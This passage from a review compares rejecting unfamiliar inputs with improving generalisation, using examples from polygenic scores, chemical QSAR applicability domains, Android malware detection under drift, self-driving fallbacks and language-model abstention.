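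For some diseases, a distance threshold could discard useful predictions. Wang and colleagues found that, for type 2 diabetes, precision (the share of people flagged by the score who had the disease) stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances. Recall (the share of people with the disease whom the score flagged) generally increased far from the training data. Rejecting the most distant people would therefore remove a group in which the score found a larger share of the cases.

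A wider interval keeps the prediction and shows the doctor how uncertain it is. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, the average 90% interval was 1.83 wide for the tenth of people most distant from the training data, about 1.8 times as wide as for the closest tenth. Suppose two people, one from each group, have an estimated genetic value of 0.8 above the average. With average-width intervals, the range would be about 0.3 to 1.3 for the closer person and about −0.1 to 1.7 for the more distant one. The doctor can be fairly confident that the first person's genetic risk is above average, but not that the second person's is.

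The intervals still need checking. In the simulations, they contained the true value 89.7% of the time for the closest tenth of people but only 82.4% for the most distant tenth, even though every variant had the same effect in everyone. Real scores can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which a wider interval doesn't correct. In Los Angeles, people further from the training data tended to have lower counts of neutrophils, another type of white blood cell, but higher scores for neutrophil count. This is partly because the score leaves out a variant that has a strong effect in people of African ancestry but is rare in the British training group.

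New training data can fix that kind of error. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* tested scores from European studies and from more diverse studies in people of African ancestry. The diverse data helped most for haemoglobin and white blood cell count, because the data included variants with large effects that are more common in people of African ancestry. The study also found that accuracy differed as much between African ancestries as between continents outside Africa, so "African" is too broad a category for choosing training data.

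Building a genetic score from more ancestry groups isn't always better than using one closely related group. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* tested seven scores on 3,180 people of African ancestry. The score from Southern African data explained 0.11% of the variation in kidney function, compared with 0.007% for the multi-ancestry score. The people tested were genetically closer to the Southern African group, which fits the idea that genetic distance affects how well a score predicts. But neither score would be useful to a patient, and the evidence for the better one is weak. Its p-value was 0.037, and if all seven scores were useless and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one result that low.

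Training on another population can also simply change which people get inaccurate predictions. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, scores for whether people start smoking became less accurate with distance from the training group, whichever ancestry group they were trained on. The correlation between distance and accuracy ranged from −0.96 for scores trained on people of European ancestry to −0.33 for those trained on people of African ancestry. People far from every training group may still get poor predictions.

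To compare the strategies directly, researchers would have to apply a distance threshold and a retrained score to the same people and count the errors and rejections. In the example of the near and far halves, suppose new data lowered the error variance in the far half from 0.8 to 0.7. Serious errors would fall from 23% to about 21% of the whole population. This is roughly half the reduction that rejection achieved, but everyone would still have a score.

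## Evidence from outside medicine

Chemists, like geneticists who use polygenic scores, measure how far a new case lies from the training data, but chemists can often test a rejected molecule in a laboratory. In malware detection, driving and language models, the consequences of a rejection and the way the data change both differ from those in genetics and chemistry.

### Chemistry and the applicability domain

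A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Regulators can use these predictions in place of some laboratory tests. The *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, which OECD member countries agreed in 2004, list the information that should accompany such a model: a defined endpoint (the property to predict), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of the model's fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic interpretation. The domain of applicability is the range of molecules for which the developer expects reliable predictions.

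A valid model can still give a poor prediction for a particular molecule. OECD (2023) therefore added principles for assessing individual predictions, including that the substance lies within the model's applicability domain. The second edition of this guidance, the *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024), covers models built with any technique. But *Limits of Prediction for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery* notes that the OECD guideline gives no binding definition of the domain, so developers compute it in different ways.

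For linear regression models, the software *QSAR-ME Profiler 2025* uses leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Here x lists the molecule's descriptors, which are numbers that summarise its structure, and X holds the descriptors of the n training molecules. The software puts a molecule outside the domain if its leverage h is at least 3p′/n, where p′ is the number of descriptors plus one. This limit is three times the average leverage of the training molecules. With five descriptors and 120 training molecules, the limit is 0.15. Leverage rises with the Mahalanobis distance, which many image detectors use.

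The same software also rejects some predictions for low confidence. For one type of classifier, it treats a prediction as outside the domain if the estimated probability of the property is between 25% and 75%. If the probabilities are accurate, this is Chow's rule with a rejection counted as a quarter as bad as an error. *PROFIS* explains that chemists define the domain by distance from either the training data or the classifier's decision boundary. The term therefore covers detectors of both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors.

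Chemists also compare molecular fingerprints, which record the small structural patterns in each molecule. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of patterns they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one has 40 patterns, the other has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) converts similarity to a distance by taking −log₂, which gives 1 in this example, but treats the distance only as a relative measure of uncertainty, not an estimate of the error.

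### Whether chemical errors grow with distance

Predictions usually get worse for less familiar molecules, though not for every property. *ToxLens* (2026) sorts test molecules into quarters by their similarity to the nearest training molecule. Average AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.77 in the least similar quarter to 0.86 in the most similar. For binding to the oestrogen receptor, it rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but for the Ames test for mutations, it changed little. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies also fell from 0.13 to 0.08 as similarity increased. Confidence was least reliable for the least familiar molecules, which is a problem for Chow's rule because it uses confidence to decide what to reject.

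*A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* found no consistent drop in accuracy as PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, became less similar to the training compounds. AUROC was 0.737 for the least similar quarter and 0.759 for the most similar, with slightly lower values in between. But the test covered only 209 compounds, and the typical one had an average similarity of about 0.45 to its five nearest training compounds. Fewer than half of 20,793 untested PFAS reached 0.3, so the test does not show how accurate the model is for most of the family.

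Rejection may also achieve little when the difference in error is small. *Odor-Sight*, a system that predicts odorant activity, accepted 380 of 420 test compounds and was wrong about 35 of them (9.2%). It would have been wrong about 6 of the 40 it rejected (15%). At a 9.2% error rate, one would expect about four errors among those 40, so the evidence that the rejected compounds were harder is about two extra errors. Rejecting them is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than 15% as bad as an error.

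*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) stresses that measures of a model's domain correlate with accuracy only on average. A model can make a larger error on a molecule well inside its domain than on one outside it, just as a polygenic score can be badly wrong for a person genetically close to the training group.

Chemists searching for new materials also want models to generalise, because they are often looking for molecules with properties beyond those in the training data. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) kept the molecules with the rarest property values out of training. Even the best model's average error was three times as high on these molecules as on familiar ones. Pretraining reduced three chemical foundation models' error on familiar molecules by 12% to 35%, but made almost no difference on the unfamiliar ones.

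More relevant training did help. In another test, Antoniuk and colleagues trained a model to predict one property and then retrained it to predict a second. Errors on unfamiliar molecules fell whenever the two properties were strongly correlated, and rose when they were only weakly correlated. *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models* (2023) reports that larger and more diverse training sets also make a model usable for a broader range of molecules.

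A detector based on structure might miss the difficult cases in *BOOM*, because a molecule can resemble the training molecules and still have an extreme property. If the detector did reject these cases, chemists would lose predictions for the molecules they were looking for. A regulator assessing a chemical's safety can more easily ask for a laboratory test instead of relying on a prediction.

### Rejecting malware that has changed

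Malware authors have a financial reason to change their programs so that detectors miss them. Harmless apps also change as developers update them. Security researchers call the combined effect concept drift.

A new family of malware usually doesn't add a class, because the correct label is still "malware". But Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) note in *Transcending Transcend* that the new family's recorded features may be indistinguishable from those of a harmless app. If so, the relation between features and labels has changed, and a detector that uses only those features can't recognise the family as malware.

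Transcend, an earlier system, rejects predictions by a method called conformal evaluation. It borrows a calculation from conformal prediction, but uses it to judge another classifier's output:

1. The classifier predicts that an app is malware or harmless.
2. The evaluator scores how poorly the app fits the predicted class. For a linear classifier, the score can be higher the closer the app is to the decision boundary.
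3. It calculates a p-value, the share of earlier apps in that class that fit at least as poorly.
4. It rejects the prediction if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

Suppose the classifier labels an app as malware, and only 30 of 1,000 earlier malware apps fit that class at least as poorly as this one. The p-value is 0.03, so with a threshold of 0.05 the system would reject the label. The developer chooses the thresholds using labelled data. The p-value doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, because new malware may not follow the same distribution as old malware.

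Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training app, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the data that Barbero and colleagues used. Their successor, Transcendent, is much faster. One version sets aside a single part of the data for calibration and took 11.5 hours. The cross-conformal version calibrates on each of ten parts in turn and combines the resulting decisions by majority vote.

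The researchers trained a linear classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years without retraining. Its average F1 score was 0.48 without rejection and 0.95 on the apps that the cross-conformal version of Transcend accepted. Using the classifier's own probabilities to reject apps raised F1 only from 0.46 to 0.53. A faster approximation of the original Transcend rejected about 26 apps a day on average, well below the 80 a day that an average company can label, according to an earlier estimate.

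With the single-calibration version, the classifier would have missed all the malware that the evaluator rejected. The evaluator may also have unnecessarily rejected harmless apps that the classifier would have correctly cleared. F1 doesn't count those apps, but an analyst would still have to check them.

### Rejection with monthly retraining

A later comparison found much smaller benefits. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested ten Android malware detectors and four versions of Transcendent on apps from 2021 to 2024. After each month, every system received labels for 400 apps and updated its classifier. A separate threshold, chosen from earlier scores without labels, was meant to reject about 400 apps a month.

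The table shows some of the results over 30 months. DeepDrebin is a neural network, and HCC learns to place similar apps close together. HCC's pseudo-loss score compares an app with its nearest training examples.

| Detector and rejection score | F1 on all apps | F1 on accepted apps | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, softmax confidence | 38.5% | 31.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% | 11.4% |
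| HCC, softmax confidence | 39.1% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 43.2% | 16.2% |
| DRMD, softmax confidence | 43.5% | 43.6% | 10.3% |

Rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16 combinations of detector and score. All four versions of Transcendent raised it, by 6 to 7 percentage points. This gain is far smaller than in the earlier study, but the studies differed in their apps, retraining and way of choosing thresholds.

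F1 can fall even when rejection works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, and a detector finds 40 of them, misses 60 and raises 30 false alarms. Its F1 is 47%. It then rejects 100 apps: 20 correct detections, 15 false alarms, 10 missed malware apps and 55 harmless apps that it had cleared. F1 on the accepted apps falls to 38%, but the error rate also falls, from 9% to 7.2%. If analysts check the rejected apps correctly, they keep the 20 detections and find 10 more malware apps. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that F1 on accepted apps doesn't measure the result after analysts' checks.

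The scores were still poor at finding errors. On average, the 400 apps with the highest uncertainty included no more than 31% of a month's errors, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. One unfamiliarity score, which measures distance from the centre of each class, did particularly badly. Among the 1% of apps it rated most familiar, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the usual rate. Unfamiliarity may be an unreliable warning for malware partly because attackers have an incentive to make malware look ordinary.

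Monthly retraining didn't stop the decline either. Every system lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 a month, or roughly 10 to 19 points a year. On three older datasets, the five methods tested declined little or not at all, so the need for retraining and rejection depends on which apps a detector has to handle.

### Learning features that stay useful

A developer can also look for slow-changing signs of malware. Two adware programs may use different code, for example, but both need to download advertisements and keep running in the background. To find such signs, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted invariant risk minimisation in *TIF*, treating each month of training data as a separate environment.

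Zheng and colleagues trained DeepDrebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones. Their method raised average F1 from 0.859 to 0.928 on apps from 2015, but only from 0.616 to 0.654 on those from 2025. The average improvement was 5.8% for malware families in the training data and 3.2% for new families. They report that during the first year their method came close to monthly retraining without new labels.

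This advantage may not last once a company retrains its detector regularly. Herzog and colleagues compared systems that all received new labels each month, and TIF had an F1 of 38.3%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary DeepDrebin. The earlier results suggest that stable features are most useful when new labels are slow to arrive.

*DRMD* (2025) combines the strategies by training a single system to classify apps, reject them and request labels. In its own tests with rejection, it beat the best alternatives by an average of 13 points on a measure of performance over time, but the gain varied widely between settings. In the later comparison, DRMD had the highest F1 on all apps, and rejection added only 0.1 points. So the system with the best predictions may gain little from rejecting the least certain ones.

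### Driving and the fallback manoeuvre

A company can quarantine an app until an analyst is free, but a moving vehicle has to keep steering when its software receives unfamiliar input. Engineers therefore specify in advance the conditions in which an automated system may drive. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include road types, speeds, times of day and weather. The operational design domain resembles a chemical model's applicability domain, but most of its limits can be checked with a map, a clock or a rain sensor.

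Unfamiliar objects can still appear within these limits. In their review of 3D applications, Li and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo in front of a driving system trained on city traffic. They distinguish this from a familiar object with an unusual feature, such as a car with a large bullbar, and from a familiar scene in different light or weather. The system should recognise the car and cope with the change in light or weather, but it may have no class for the kangaroo.

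A self-driving car's vision system may misclassify an unknown object or ignore it entirely. If it ignores the object, a confidence-based detector has no prediction to reject. Researchers have built several test sets for this problem. Lost and Found uses real photographs, StreetHazards uses synthetic scenes, and Fishyscapes uses both. Synthetic scenes let researchers test many hazards safely, but a detector may respond to signs of artificial editing that wouldn't appear on a real road.

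When a vehicle can't continue safely or leaves its operational design domain, it needs a fallback. Some systems alert a human driver to take over. A vehicle without a driver has to reach a safer state itself, such as by pulling over and stopping. At 100 km/h, braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres. The vehicle must still avoid obstacles over that distance, so it still depends on the perception system that has just received unfamiliar input.

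False alarms would also be much more frequent than in a clinic. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would flag 1,800 of them. Even with one false alarm in 10,000 images, the vehicle would have between three and four an hour. Stopping each time would be dangerous on a busy road, so the vehicle might instead respond to a single flag by slowing down or comparing the image with data from another sensor.

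Other sensors may let the vehicle respond to an object without identifying it. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, can show that something solid is in the road even if it matches no class in the model. Li and colleagues expect combining images with 3D data to improve reliability, but they note that 3D scans are sparse and incomplete, which makes it harder to separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. For avoiding a collision, though, generalising from known obstacles to any large solid object may be more useful than rejecting everything the model can't name.

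### Language models and abstention

A large language model learns from text on so many subjects that developers often can't tell whether a domain is unseen. Unfamiliar wording is a poor guide to whether the model can answer a question. A question about a rare disease may look new even though a paper in the training text answers it, and an ordinary question may depend on an event that happened after training ended.

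The usual definition of semantic shift doesn't fit well either. A model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so it could in principle correctly answer a new kind of question. It may still lack the necessary information, or the question may have no answer. In these cases the model can abstain, or decline to answer, which is a form of selective prediction.

A classifier's probability for a label can be an estimate of the chance that the label is correct. A language model's probability for a sentence is harder to interpret, because differently worded sentences can give the same answer. A developer can instead generate several answers and measure how often they agree in meaning. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, since the model may repeat the same mistake each time.

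How developers score a model also affects whether it should abstain. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, so a developer who trains it to maximise its score has a reason to make it guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, answering has a higher expected score only when the probability p of being right satisfies

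p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule again, where abstaining is a quarter as bad as making an error, when both are compared with a correct answer. The calculation shows why a test that scores only accuracy can favour guessing, but not how often any particular model guesses or whether it can estimate its chance of being right.

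Better generalisation helps with some questions, while others call for abstention. Broader training may let a model answer more questions correctly, and access to current documents can supply facts missing from its training data. Neither helps when nobody knows the answer, and a model with a search tool still needs to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer.

### Rejection costs, speed of change and new classes

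*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) separates domain shift, in which the source of the data changes, from concept drift, in which the data change over time. The mix of the two differs across the four fields.

| Field | After a rejection | How the data change | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | A laboratory test or a lost candidate | Chemists turn to new kinds of molecule | Uncommon when the property is fixed |
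| Malware detection | Quarantine and an analyst's check | Month by month, partly to evade detection | New families, usually with the same two labels |
| Driving | Slowing down, a handover or a stop | Within minutes, as the place and weather change | Unknown objects on the road |
| Language models | The user looks elsewhere | Facts change, and users ask new questions | No fixed list of possible answers |

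A strict threshold makes more sense when rejecting an input causes few problems and there is a reliable alternative to the model's prediction. Testing a molecule in the laboratory may be slow, but the delay is usually acceptable. In malware detection, a company can reject only as many apps as its analysts can check, and a threshold that suits one month may reject too many a few months later. A language model that declines to answer does little harm to someone who can check a reference book, but more to someone who needs urgent advice and has no other source.

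Rapid change in the data affects both generalisation and rejection, since a detector's threshold can go out of date along with the model's predictions. New classes are a reason to prefer rejection only if the system has a useful response to them, and on the road that response has to begin within seconds.
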